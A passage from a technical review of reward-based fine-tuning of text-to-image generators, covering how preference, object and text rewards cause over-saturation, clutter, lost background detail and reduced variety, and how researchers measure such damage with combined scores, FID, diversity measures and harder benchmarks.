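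Lengthening the question to rule out specific tricks worked when there were only a few to exclude, but became unreliable with four or more conditions. Using separate questions about the hour, minute and second hands and adding up the scores was more robust, but took more computation. ArtifactReward uses one question with several conditions, so it is closer to the less robust approach.

Training against a fault detector can also cause detail loss. In *DiffDoctor*, Yiyang Wang, Xi Chen and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1 Schnell, a faster relative of FLUX.1-dev, to reduce the faults found by a detector that estimates the probability that each pixel is part of a fault. Their first detector had learned from pictures in which hands and faces were usually malformed, so it marked almost every hand and face as faulty. Training against it turned the pictures into a blur. The detected faults fell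 sharply, but the ImageReward score also dropped, from 1.18 to about −0.9.

Training with a better detector, itself trained on more than a million examples, greatly reduced faults in the first three epochs (rounds of training) without lowering the ImageReward score. By the tenth epoch, the pictures had overly smooth patterns and the score had fallen to 0.90. Adding the ordinary flow-matching loss on real images kept the score at 1.18. So even with the better detector, training needed early stopping or a constraint such as this loss.

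*DiffDoctor* also reports that small, complex regions are more likely to contain faults. For example, a face of 60 by 70 pixels is malformed more often than one of 300 by 350. A generator might avoid penalties by drawing faces larger, so a reward for avoiding faults could encourage oversized subjects too. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason to check subject size when training with such a reward.

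None of this shows that the models trained with ArtifactReward exploited it. In both the clock and *DiffDoctor* experiments, the program used the scorer's gradients, which indicate how to change each pixel to improve the score. Hong and colleagues' training uses only the scores, which probably makes weaknesses harder to find. Their gains on outside benchmarks also suggest that the generator had not simply learned to exploit ArtifactReward. But ArtifactReward scored the faulty picture higher in 19% of the test pairs, so it does have weaknesses. Its mistakes also matter more late in training, because as more pictures get full marks from the detector, ArtifactReward determines the advantages in more groups.

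A fault detector can check for something closer to lost detail. *RealGen* (2025) uses a detector of AI-generated pictures, also based on a Qwen2.5-VL model, that checks for signs such as overly smooth skin and unnatural background blur. It combines this detector with a second one and a score for how well the picture matches the prompt. Such a reward could discourage some loss of texture, but it would mark down two well-drawn trains on a plain background only if the detectors treat the missing station as a sign of a fake.

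## Human-preference rewards: detail marked down, or added to excess

Most people would presumably choose a bear in a forest over a bear on a blank page. A preference scorer predicts such choices, so it should reward the scenery that object and text rewards ignore, and the HPS-trained Janus-Pro did draw rich backgrounds. But Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that preference scorers tend to give richly detailed pictures low marks. Most of the training runs on these scorers instead produced pictures with too much colour, sharpness and decoration, or nearly the same picture every time.

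### Why a fuller picture can match its caption less well

HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP that their developers retrained on people's choices. ImageReward comes from BLIP, a similar model. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores how closely the lists point in the same direction. Ba and colleagues argue that this treats the picture and the caption as if they should hold the same information, although no caption describes everything in a picture. They also argue that the retrained scorers inherit this flaw.

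They split the information in a picture v into two parts:

I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v | t)

I(v; t) is what the picture shares with the caption t, and I(v | t) is everything else, such as texture, lighting and atmosphere. They then approximate the CLIP score as

score ≈ I(v; t) / √( I(t) · I(v) )

Suppose a caption holds 4 units of information and two pictures both show all of it. The picture with nothing else in it scores 4/√(4 · 4) = 1, while the one with 12 further units of detail scores 4/√(4 · 16) = 0.5. Correcting parts of the prompt that a generator gets wrong therefore raises the score, but adding detail after the prompt is fully drawn lowers it. Ba and colleagues conclude that such scorers could improve older generators like Stable Diffusion 1.5 but would push Stable Diffusion 3.5 towards sparse pictures.

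The formula is an analogy, since CLIP doesn't calculate quantities of information. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument's claim that training leads CLIP to keep only the information that helps match a picture to its caption. If CLIP discarded the forest entirely, the forest couldn't lower the score. How much detail lowers the score has to be measured.

### How much detail costs

Ba and colleagues started with Pick-a-Pic, a collection of picture pairs in which a person chose one of the two. They used a language model to expand 360,000 of its prompts and recent generators to draw a new, more elaborate picture from each. Every prompt then had three pictures: the rejected one, the chosen one and the new one. The table shows how often each scorer ranked them in the expected order. ICT-HP is the scorer that Ba and colleagues propose.

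| Scorer | Chosen above rejected | New above chosen | New above rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% | 86.9% |
| ICT-HP | 66.4% | 100% | 100% |

CLIP ranked the new picture above the chosen one only slightly more than half the time. PickScore did so three times out of four, which would be unlikely if it were strongly biased against detail. However, the new pictures come from better generators, so their other merits may have outweighed a penalty for detail.

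A second comparison avoids this problem by using one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, for both the short and the expanded prompts. Expanding the prompts lowered the CLIP score from 0.340 to 0.326, ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914 and PickScore from 22.03 to 22.01. The aesthetic score, which does not take the prompt into account, rose from 6.56 to 6.78. Training the same generator on ImageReward raised its ImageReward score by 0.101, so the drop from expanding the prompts was about 40% of the gain from training. Training it on PickScore raised its PickScore by 0.685, so the drop there was only about 3% of the gain. Some of the drop may be justified, because a picture generated from an expanded prompt can stray from the original request.

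### Scores that don't charge for detail

The ICT score (for "image-contained-text") measures how much of the caption a picture contains. Its training labels come from a capped CLIP score:

C(I, P) = min( CLIP(I, P) / θ , 1 )

where I is the picture, P the short prompt and θ a threshold for a good match. If θ were 0.30, a picture with a CLIP score of 0.24 would get 0.8, and pictures with 0.30 and 0.36 would both get 1. The chosen picture gets this label. The rejected one gets its own value or the chosen picture's, whichever is lower, and the new picture always gets 1. Ba and colleagues retrained CLIP to predict these labels, with a label of 0 for any picture paired with another picture's prompt.

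The ICT score stops rising once a picture contains everything in the prompt. The HP ("high-preference") score is meant to supply the reward from that point on. It is based on the picture alone and is trained to rank the new picture above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one, by a set margin. ICT-HP multiplies the two scores.

ICT-HP's average accuracy was 88.8%, against 79.0% for PickScore, but the whole gain comes from pairs that include a new picture. The dataset ranks the new picture first by design, so a scorer could reach 100% on these pairs by learning to recognise pictures from recent generators. On the pairs that people had judged, ICT-HP was less accurate than PickScore.

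Training a generator on the new scores gave more convincing results. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts, and the generator trained on HP won 71% of its comparisons with the base model. The one trained on ICT-HP won 67% against the base model and 71% against a version trained on PickScore. Ba and colleagues also measured the pictures' JPEG file sizes, since fine texture takes more data to store. File size rose by 7% with HP and 5% with ICT-HP. Noise also makes files larger, so the votes are better evidence that the annotators liked the added detail.

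The same experiment gives little support to the prediction that existing preference scorers make pictures sparse. Training on CLIP shrank the files by 11%, but it also cut the GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.13. At that score the generator can hardly draw the requested objects, which is a worse problem than a bias against detail. Ba and colleagues say that HPSv2 mostly changed the tone of the pictures, ImageReward changed almost nothing, and PickScore added detail but distorted style and colour.

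### Harsh edges and clutter

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL*, studied the opposite problem, excess detail. They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS and had a large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rate the pictures for harsh sharpening, details unrelated to the prompt, and artificial grid patterns, each on a scale from 0 (no fault) to 5 (extreme fault).

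| Training | Sharpening | Irrelevant detail | Grid pattern | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| DanceGRPO | 2.76 | 2.69 | 0.68 | 2.04 |
| DanceGRPO with KL penalty | 2.37 | 2.03 | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| DanceGRPO stopped early | 3.16 | 3.17 | 0.83 | 2.39 |
| Pref-GRPO | 2.59 | 2.20 | 0.73 | 1.84 |
| DanceGRPO with Tan and colleagues' changes | 1.81 | 1.59 | 0.37 | 1.26 |

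DanceGRPO tripled the judge's mean rating. The sharpening also shows up in a direct measurement of how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, which rose more than fivefold, from 977 to 5,348. Stopping training early made the ratings worse, which suggests these faults appear well before the end of training.

Other preference scores didn't penalise the excess detail. ImageReward rose from 1.09 to 1.16, the aesthetic score rose slightly and PickScore stayed the same. The CLIP score fell from 0.388 to 0.361, as Ba and colleagues' formula would predict for pictures full of things the prompt didn't mention. They criticise CLIP for marking down unmentioned detail, but here that tendency helped reveal the excess.

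Tan and colleagues trace part of the problem to how DanceGRPO forms its groups. All the pictures in a group start from the same noise, so they share a layout and differ mainly in surface detail. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so features that all the pictures share have no net effect on training. For example, if four pictures of a baseball pitcher differ only in the texture of the grass, the generator can learn only about that texture from their rewards.

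Their method, DGPO, therefore uses shared starting noise in 30 of every 40 training rounds and gives each picture its own noise in the other 10, so that layouts vary too. It also adds a penalty to keep the model's predictions of the finished picture consistent from one denoising step to the next. These changes cut the mean fault rating by 38% while keeping 88% of the gain in HPS. The reward was the same, so much of the excess came from the training procedure. The fault rating was still nearly twice the base model's.

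The scale measures only excess detail, so a picture can get a low rating even if it has lost its scenery. A judge looking for irrelevant detail might even object to a forest that wasn't in the prompt.

### Small gaps in the score

*Pref-GRPO* also used FLUX.1-dev, this time trained with Flow-GRPO using HPSv2 as the reward. The score kept rising, but at around step 160 the images began to turn severely over-saturated. With UnifiedReward as the reward, they became unnaturally dark, though more gradually.

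Here too, scores not used in training did not reveal the damage. The HPSv2-trained model scored higher than the base model on ImageReward (1.34 against 1.27), PickScore and the aesthetic score. Its score on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects are present, fell from 62.9% to 59.3%, making GenEval a better warning than the other preference scores. With UnifiedReward as the reward, GenEval rose as well, and none of these scores reflected the darkness.

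*Pref-GRPO* attributes the problem to illusory advantage, the magnifying of tiny score gaps when training divides them by the group's standard deviation. If eight pictures have HPS scores of 0.280, 0.281 and so on up to 0.287, the standard deviation is about 0.0023. The top picture scores 0.0035 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.0035/0.0023, or about +1.53.

Its remedy is to replace the scores with win rates:

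w_i = (number of comparisons that picture i wins) / (G − 1)

Win rates don't shrink the influence of a group of near-identical pictures, although the paper presents their wider spread as the cure for the magnified gaps. The program still divides the win rates by their own standard deviation. If the eight pictures rank in a clear order, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, and the top picture's advantage is again +1.53.

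Win rates do remove the extra benefit of an extreme score. Suppose the top picture is so saturated that it scores 0.300 instead of 0.287. With raw scores, its advantage rises to +2.51 and the runner-up's falls from +1.09 to +0.15, so training mostly reinforces the saturated picture. With win rates, its advantage stays at +1.53 because it already wins all seven comparisons.

A control experiment in *Pref-GRPO* supports this reading. It kept UnifiedReward as the scorer but converted its scores into win rates, which left the order of the pictures unchanged. The drift towards darkness became much weaker. Benchmark scores improved only a little, with GenEval rising from 67.3% to 68.1%. Replacing UnifiedReward with a model built to directly compare two pictures raised GenEval further, to 70.5%, but more than doubled scoring time, from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

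When Tan and colleagues tested Pref-GRPO, it lowered their fault rating by only 10%. They list HPS as the reward for that run, so the run probably used win rates without the better judge.

### PickScore and the loss of variety

Jie Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in separate runs on PickScore, objects, and text. Without a KL penalty, the object and text runs scored lower on every general quality rating. The PickScore run improved on all of them.

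| Training | PickScore on test prompts | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

Yet the unpenalised model had settled on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly the same picture. All the ratings in the table assess one picture at a time, so a model can score highly by repeating the same attractive picture for a prompt. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, a quarter of the value used for objects and text, kept the variety but lowered PickScore by 0.10.

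Training on a preference scorer encourages repetitive pictures more than training on a pass-or-fail check does. With a pass-or-fail check, an ideal model trained with a KL penalty keeps the relative odds of all passing pictures, however weak the penalty is. PickScore, however, rarely gives two pictures the same score, so as the penalty weakens, the model's output for each prompt narrows to the highest-scoring picture. The reward itself therefore leads to sameness, whereas under an object reward sameness must have another cause, such as the shared weights.

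The PickScore run in *GRPO-Guard* shows how a gold score can fail. After 1,020 steps of Flow-GRPO without a penalty, PickScore had risen from 21.5 to 23.1, and the average of the three gold scores was 1.16, a large improvement over the base model's 1. But in the example pictures, faces were nearly identical regardless of the starting noise, and bodies had distorted proportions. The paper judges the results impractical for real use.

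Most of the rise in the gold average came from ImageReward, whose score went from 1.06 to 1.40. ImageReward and HPSv2, two of the three gold scorers, were trained on human choices between pictures, as PickScore was, so they favor many of the same qualities. Like PickScore, they also can't compare one output with another. With corrected clipping, faces varied more and bodies looked realistic, but the gold average rose only from 1.16 to 1.20, which gives little indication of these changes.

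### Low detail from a sampling setting

Not every plain picture is a product of reward training. Many generators use classifier-free guidance, a setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt. At each denoising step, the network predicts one velocity with the prompt, v_c, and one without it, v_0, and the program exaggerates the difference:

v = v_0 + w · (v_c − v_0)

At w = 1, this is the ordinary prediction. Higher values push the picture further towards whatever the prompt makes more likely.

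*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* compares settings on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the prompt "A cat wearing ski goggles is exploring in the snow." Without guidance, the base model's pictures varied a lot but were poorly drawn and often didn't match the prompt. Guidance corrected both problems but reduced variety and gave the pictures a distinctive low-detail look. With reward training and no guidance, the pictures were about as varied and matched the prompt about as well as the base model's guided pictures, but had more detail. Adding guidance to the trained model simplified its pictures again.

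A fair test for detail loss must therefore use the same guidance before and after training. If a developer compares an unguided base model with a guided trained one, some of the missing detail may be due to guidance rather than training. Conversely, a trained model sampled without guidance could look richer than a guided base model even if training had removed some detail. In these runs, reward training slightly increased background detail even when both models used guidance, so training on a score doesn't always reduce detail.

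### Faults that come and go

The reward in that experiment was PickScore plus a tenth of a prompt-match score, obtained by asking a vision-language model whether the picture matched its caption. The paper compares Flow-GRPO with a new training method, and the main runs used neither guidance nor a KL penalty. The new method generates two pictures from the same starting noise, with a little randomness added along the way, and takes the difference between them. It then shifts the velocity at every denoising step towards the better picture, by an amount that depends on the gap in reward. Flow-GRPO instead reinforces the random noise that accompanied a good score, although most of that noise is unrelated to the reward.

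At matched reward, the two methods produced different pictures. Flow-GRPO's style had clearly drifted on every prompt the researchers tried, including one for a girl with pigtails holding a giant sunflower. At epochs 670 and 1,000, it drew most prompts as simple cartoons. These pictures lost detail under a reward that includes human preference, but other checkpoints had other styles, so the change looks more like random drift than a consistent pull towards plainness.

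Flow-GRPO also produced grids and stripes that appeared and disappeared during training. Strong horizontal stripes covered almost every picture at epoch 830 but were gone by epoch 835, so a developer who inspected only the later checkpoint would have missed them. According to the paper, the reward probably penalises these patterns, but only weakly. The new method showed no such patterns after equally long training.

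It still suffered from over-optimisation. Its pictures looked best at around 200 epochs. After that, variety declined, colours became steadily more saturated, and eventually even the PickScore part of the reward began to fall.

### What follows from the scorer

Over-saturation seems to come from preference scorers rather than from the training method. It appeared under HPSv2 with Flow-GRPO, under HPS with Janus-Pro, which has no denoising steps, and under a reward containing PickScore with the finite-difference method. The loss of variety also depends on the scorer. In the finite-difference experiments, variety fell fastest with PickScore alone and slowest with the prompt-match score alone, and at equal reward the two training methods lost variety at about the same rate.

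Grids and stripes vary more with the training method than with the reward. They also appear in the DanceGRPO pictures in *GRPO-Guard*, where the rewards were for objects and text, and they disappeared when the finite-difference method replaced Flow-GRPO. Harsh sharpening and clutter seem to depend on both the method and the reward, since DGPO used the same reward and reduced them but didn't remove them.

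Empty backgrounds come mainly from rewards that check for named objects, and frame-filling letters from rewards that read text. Neither was the typical result of any preference-trained run covered here. CLIP and ImageReward do have the bias against detail that Ba and colleagues describe, but it is much weaker in PickScore, and the pictures from preference training mostly show other faults.

If CLIP marks down unrequested detail and HPSv2 encourages excess, adding the two scores should offset some of each fault. In a run reported in *Pref-GRPO*, the combined reward raised GenEval from the base model's 62.9% to 64.9%, whereas HPSv2 alone lowered it to 59.3%. The combined reward also reduced the over-saturation but did not eliminate it.

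## Measuring the damage that the reward does not record

In several of these runs, preference scores rose while the pictures turned dark, over-saturated or nearly identical. To know when to stop training, a developer therefore needs a second measure, chosen as carefully as the reward. Researchers have tried combining the reward with a quality rating, averaging several scorers, comparing whole sets of pictures and testing on harder prompts.

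### A score that combines success and quality

Wang and colleagues multiply the reward by a quality rating to get what they call a corrected score:

corrected score = r · (u − 3) + 0.2

Here r is the score on the trained task and u is the average of UnifiedReward's ratings for alignment, coherence and style. That average mostly falls between 3 and 4, so subtracting 3 makes small changes in it count for more. Adding 0.2 only shifts the lines on a chart. On the text task, the base model scores 0.584 and its three ratings average 3.426, so its corrected score is 0.584 × 0.426 + 0.2 = 0.449.

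| Model | Text score r | Mean rating u | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.584 | 3.426 | 0.449 |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.871 | 3.400 | 0.548 |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.954 | 3.295 | 0.481 |
| GDRO, 300 steps | 0.872 | 3.419 | 0.570 |

GDRO's published ratings actually give 0.565, not the published 0.570, but the order stays the same.

The corrected score drops from the first Flow-GRPO checkpoint to the second while the text score is still rising, so it detects the downturn. But it ranks the last checkpoint above the base model, even though people chose the base model's pictures for quality about four times as often. This ranking is partly reasonable, because the corrected score also counts correct lettering, which the base model often got wrong.

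The number subtracted from u determines how much lost quality a gain in lettering can offset. With 2 instead of 3, the product r · (u − 2) would be 0.83 for the base model, 1.22 after 160 steps and 1.24 after 400, so there would be no downturn. With 3.1, the last checkpoint would fall just below the base model. Wang and colleagues chose 3 because of where the ratings lay, not because it matched people's judgements.

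On the object task, the corrected score averages only the coherence and style ratings. It is 0.465 for the base model, 0.476 for Flow-GRPO at a GenEval score of 0.85, and 0.464 at 0.89. The paper's chart shows the decline starting after about 100 GPU hours, long before the run reached 0.85 at 250 hours. With the alignment rating included, the three values would have been 0.438, 0.507 and 0.509, and the almost flat drawings at 0.89 would have scored highest.

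They had good reason to drop alignment, because the object prompts don't mention scenery. But they knew this rating would mislead only because they had already seen the pictures lose detail as the rating rose. A developer training on a new reward doesn't know in advance which ratings to leave out. The corrected score is therefore better at tracking damage that someone has already noticed than at revealing a new kind. To test whether it can reveal new damage, researchers would have to set the formula before training and compare the scores with human votes afterwards.

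GDRO has the highest corrected score with or without alignment, so the choice didn't affect which method won. The formula was also useful when training broke down. Wang and colleagues tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse pictures. Its GenEval score rose from 0.618 to 0.649 even though some of the pictures were starting to collapse, while the corrected score fell from 0.465 to 0.416.

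### Averaging several scorers

The gold score in *GRPO-Guard* is the average of three ratios, each the trained model's score divided by the base model's. After Flow-GRPO had trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on objects, the ratios were 0.81 for HPSv2, 0.80 for ImageReward and 0.92 for UnifiedReward. After training on text, they were 0.94, 0.77 and 0.93, so most of the drop there came from ImageReward.

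Such ratios depend on where each scale starts. UnifiedReward's ratings start at 1, so even the worst possible picture would score 30% of the base model's 3.31, whereas ImageReward's scores can fall below zero. Averaging the ratios therefore tends to give ImageReward more influence than the other two, even though nobody chose that weighting.

Whether the gold scores detect damage also depends on the prompts. *GRPO-Guard* computes all three gold scores on PickScore's test prompts, whichever reward the model was trained on. For the object and text runs, this shows whether the damage has spread to ordinary requests. But if a model fills the frame with lettering only when a prompt asks for lettering, its gold score could stay at 1, because few of the test prompts ask for lettering.

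A gold score is a useful check only if its mistakes differ from those of the reward. The gold average fell when the object and text rewards damaged the pictures, but it rose under PickScore, which has much more in common with two of the three gold scorers. Leaving the scorers out of training is therefore not enough to make them a good check on every reward.

Averaging removes only the errors that scorers don't share. If n scorers each have a typical error s, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

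s · √( (1 + (n − 1) · ρ) / n )

If three scorers each have a typical error of s and their errors are unrelated, the error of their average is 0.58 s. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, it is 0.89 s, so the two extra scorers remove only about a tenth of the error. The 0.7 is invented, but there is evidence that image scorers share errors. Hong and colleagues found that scorers for aesthetics, human preference and prompt match all tend to miss distorted objects. *AsyncDiff* (2025), a paper on improving how generators remove noise, reports that some existing metrics tend to reward added local detail but respond little to subtle artefacts or faint background noise. An average of such scorers may detect flat fur and brickwork but miss grain or faint stripes.

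### Comparing sets of pictures

All of these scorers rate one picture at a time, so they cannot measure a loss of variety. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for not using ImageReward or PickScore to measure reward hacking, and compares sets of pictures instead.

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, starts by running every picture through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network that turns it into a long list of numbers, called features. For each set of pictures, the program computes the average features μ and a matrix Σ that records how the features vary together. The distance between sets p and q is

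FD = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖² + tr( Σ_p + Σ_q − 2 · (Σ_q^½ · Σ_p · Σ_q^½)^½ )

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the spreads. If the base model's pictures have an average of 0 and a spread of 3, and the trained model's have an average of 1 and a spread of 1, the distance is 1² + 2² = 5. The distance therefore grows both when the typical picture changes and when the pictures become more alike. FD-DINOv2 uses the same formula with features from another network, DINOv2, and its values are on a different scale.

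Researchers typically use FID to compare generated pictures with real photographs. Passaro and colleagues instead compare 64 pictures from the trained generator for each prompt with 64 from the base model, so a high value means that training has changed the pictures a lot, whether or not they look realistic. Since 64 pictures give only a rough estimate of how thousands of features vary together, the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute values.

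The diversity measure uses DreamSim, a network trained to judge visual similarity as people do. DreamSim turns each picture into a vector z, scaled to unit length, and the similarity of two pictures is z · z′. Diversity is the average of 1 − z · z′ over pairs of pictures made from the same prompt. It is 0 if all the pictures are identical, and 0.3 if the average similarity is 0.7.

### The same GenEval score, with different amounts of drift

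Passaro and colleagues compared several ways of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the object reward. Because the damage grows as training continues, they evaluated each run at its first checkpoint to reach a GenEval score of 0.95. They report each measure as two numbers, the first for GenEval's test prompts and the second for DrawBench, the varied prompts that Jie Liu and colleagues also used. Flow-GRPO's FID, for example, is 114.32/125.61.

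| Method, at GenEval 0.95 | FID, object prompts | FID, DrawBench | FD-DINOv2, object prompts | Diversity, object prompts | Diversity, DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (GenEval 0.63) | – | – | – | 0.302 | 0.274 |
| Flow-GRPO | 114 | 126 | 1,019 | 0.155 | 0.189 |
| DiffusionNFT | 144 | 159 | 1,352 | 0.109 | 0.143 |
| AWM | 159 | 184 | 1,412 | 0.095 | 0.132 |
| RAM, β = 3 | 113 | 122 | 1,030 | 0.184 | 0.214 |
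| RAM with MMD term, β = 2 | 111 | 121 | 990 | 0.200 | 0.224 |
| RAM with DreamSim term, β = 2 | 115 | 122 | 1,034 | 0.218 | 0.233 |

AWM and RAM, like DiffusionNFT, don't need Flow-GRPO's randomised steps. RAM trains the generator on its own finished pictures with a version of the ordinary flow-matching loss, weighted by each picture's advantage. The coefficient β again sets how strongly the generator is pulled towards the base model.

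A GenEval score of 0.95 gives little information about what else has changed. On object prompts, Flow-GRPO lost about half of the base model's variety and AWM lost more than two thirds. AWM also lost half of its variety on DrawBench, where no detector had rewarded the pictures. Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT and AWM are each represented by a single checkpoint, so small gaps between them may be due to chance. When Passaro and colleagues trained RAM three times with β at 1, the FID had a standard deviation of 16. The FID gap of 45 between Flow-GRPO and AWM is almost three times that standard deviation.

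Speed doesn't explain the differences. AWM reached the target 8 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT reached it 24 times as fast, and both drifted further than Flow-GRPO. But RAM with β = 3 was 44 times as fast and drifted about as far as Flow-GRPO, with more variety.

A distance from the base model increases with improvements as well as damage. To draw a dog to the right of a tie, the generator has to stop drawing dogs that wear ties, and that increases the distance. Comparing methods at the same GenEval score solves most of this problem, because each method has had to make roughly the same corrections. But the distance doesn't show how the pictures changed, since emptier backgrounds, stronger colours and added clutter could all give the same FID. Diversity doesn't measure detail either, since 64 silhouettes in different colours and poses may differ a lot. A developer can use these numbers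 to decide which checkpoints to look at first, but still has to look at the pictures to find out what went wrong.

### Rewarding a picture for what the others lack

Passaro and colleagues also use such distances to guide training. A KL penalty acts on the individual denoising steps, so it controls the finished pictures only indirectly. They keep that penalty and add a term for how far the whole set of pictures has moved:

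maximise average reward − λ · R(p, p_base) − β · (KL penalty)

Here p is the distribution of pictures that the generator now draws for a prompt, p_base is the base model's distribution, R measures the gap between them, and λ sets the weight given to that gap.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each picture, while R describes a whole set. To get from one to the other, Passaro and colleagues calculate how R would change if the generator drew a given picture slightly more often. A picture that would narrow the gap earns a bonus and one that would widen it pays a penalty. For one choice of R, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the bonus is simple:

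d_i = (average distance from picture i to the others in its group) − (average distance from picture i to the base model's pictures)

The first part discourages the generator from repeating itself, and the second keeps it near the base model. The program measures distance between latents, the compressed versions of pictures that Stable Diffusion works on, and uses eight reference pictures from the base model for each prompt. It then adds the bonus to the usual advantage:

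A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r) + λ · (d_i − mean(d))

Suppose a group for "a photo of a wine glass and a bear" holds three similar silhouettes on white and one bear in a forest clearing, and all four pass the object check, so the usual advantages are zero. The silhouettes are 2 units from each other, 8 from the clearing and 8 from the base model's pictures, while the clearing is 5 from the base model's pictures. The average distance to the other three images is 4 for each silhouette and 8 for the clearing, so the bonuses are 4 − 8 = −4 and 8 − 5 = +3. The mean bonus is −2.25, so with λ at 0.1 the advantages are about −0.18 for each silhouette and +0.53 for the clearing.

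The distances are invented, but the example shows how the term makes training favour the detailed picture in a group where the object reward alone gives no signal. Because the program doesn't divide the bonus by its standard deviation, it doesn't magnify tiny differences between pictures. Like the KL penalty, though, the term can only preserve what the base model already drew, and Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that this includes the base model's biases.

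They tried two other versions. One uses the Fréchet distance as R, which requires three pretrained networks and statistics collected in advance. The other uses DreamSim and rewards a picture only for differing from the rest of its group, with nothing to keep the model close to the base model. To keep the comparison fair, they did not count wins or losses measured by a network that a version had trained on, or by a close relative of that network. The diversity figures come from a part of DreamSim that none of the versions used in training.

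At a GenEval score of 0.95, the improvement over a well-chosen KL penalty was modest. With the MMD term, diversity was 9% higher than for RAM at β = 3, and the difference in FID was within the variation between runs. The gap was wider at 0.96. Of the β values that Passaro and colleagues tried for plain RAM, only β = 2 reached that score in all three runs, with an FID of 120 and a diversity of 0.174. The three new versions had FIDs of 111 to 114 and diversities of 0.193 to 0.225. Even the best of these kept only three quarters of the base model's diversity.

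On the text task, raising the KL penalty weight β from 2 to 5 was enough alone to lower plain RAM's FID on the text prompts from 219 to 137, while its text score stayed at 0.96. The MMD term lowered FID further, to 125. With the DreamSim term, FID was 136, about the same as for plain RAM with β at 5, but diversity was 17% higher. On the object task, raising β stopped helping at 4, because the model then no longer reached a score of 0.95.

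The new terms make each training step take 3% to 9% longer, and the ImageReward and PickScore results stay close to plain RAM's. For the prompt "A zebra to the right of a fire hydrant", the published examples are more varied than plain RAM's and closer to the base model's. It is less certain how much of the scenery is kept, since no reported measure isolates it.

### What harder benchmarks add

Harder prompts alone may not make a benchmark reliable, because its scoring can also become inaccurate. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang et al., 2025) shows that the original GenEval has become less accurate as generators have improved. It compares GenEval's scores with 23,226 human judgements of pictures from eight generators. GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of the human scores for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. *EPIC* found the same kind of error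 in a small audit, in which GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of 227 pictures GenEval had marked as failures did meet the prompt.

FLUX.1-dev scored 62.9% on GenEval but 73.1% with human judges. A generator trained from that starting point could gain up to about 10 points by making correct pictures easier for the detector to recognise, without producing more correct pictures. For example, Kamath and colleagues note that a correct picture of a suitcase under a table is likely to fail because the boxes around the two objects overlap. Training on this score would reward moving the objects apart, which is consistent with the separated objects on plain backgrounds that Zhang and Liu found.

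GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each made up of 3 to 10 "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, counts or relations. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. Half of its 40 kinds of object come from outside the list that the old detector was trained on, and counts go up to seven. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers a question about each atom, which removes the rule about overlapping boxes. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), which describes a system that checks and edits its own pictures, gives the usual formula for combining the answers:

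g = exp( (1/K) · Σ log p_k )

where K is the number of questions and p_k is the probability that the vision-language model gives to the correct answer on question k. This is a geometric mean, so one failure costs a lot. If four of the five answers have a probability of 0.95 and the other has 0.05, the score is 0.53, while an ordinary average would be 0.77.

The benchmark was very hard when it appeared. Human judges found that the best of the eight generators got everything right on only 35.8% of prompts. Generators are already doing better on it. *Look Back to Move Forward* reports a score of 84.3 out of 100, using up to five rounds of generation and editing per prompt. *CAST* (2026), which proposes training with rewards for composition, found that even without further training FLUX.2-dev scored at least 0.95 on 18.8% of prompts.

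Harder prompts don't make the benchmark sensitive to lost detail. If a prompt asks for three pigs jumping over a sheep, an image with five pigs would fail, but three flat pigs jumping over a flat sheep on a blank background could earn full marks. Some attributes do require shading or texture, since a metal flamingo has to look like metal, but the questions cover only what the prompt mentions. In their study of the original GenEval, Kamath and colleagues also asked annotators whether the objects were well formed, to help them judge prompt match separately from quality. The analysis uses only the answers about match. *CAST* measures general quality with a separate benchmark.

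Ping and colleagues trained several generators with the GenEval 2 score as the only reward, using 20,000 prompts generated from the benchmark's templates. On prompts outside the benchmark, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP scores rose at first and then fell, while the score on the trained task kept improving. A harder test gives the generator more to learn before it reaches the maximum score, but does no more to prevent damage to the background.

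UniGenBench, which *Pref-GRPO* introduced, covers more of the scene. Its 600 prompts range from illustration to film and storytelling, and each comes with one to five points to check. Gemini-2.5-Pro marks each point as met or not and gives a reason. The points cover ten areas, including style, actions, layout, lettering and logical reasoning. An image with an over-dominant sign would lose marks if the sign crowded out something the points check for.

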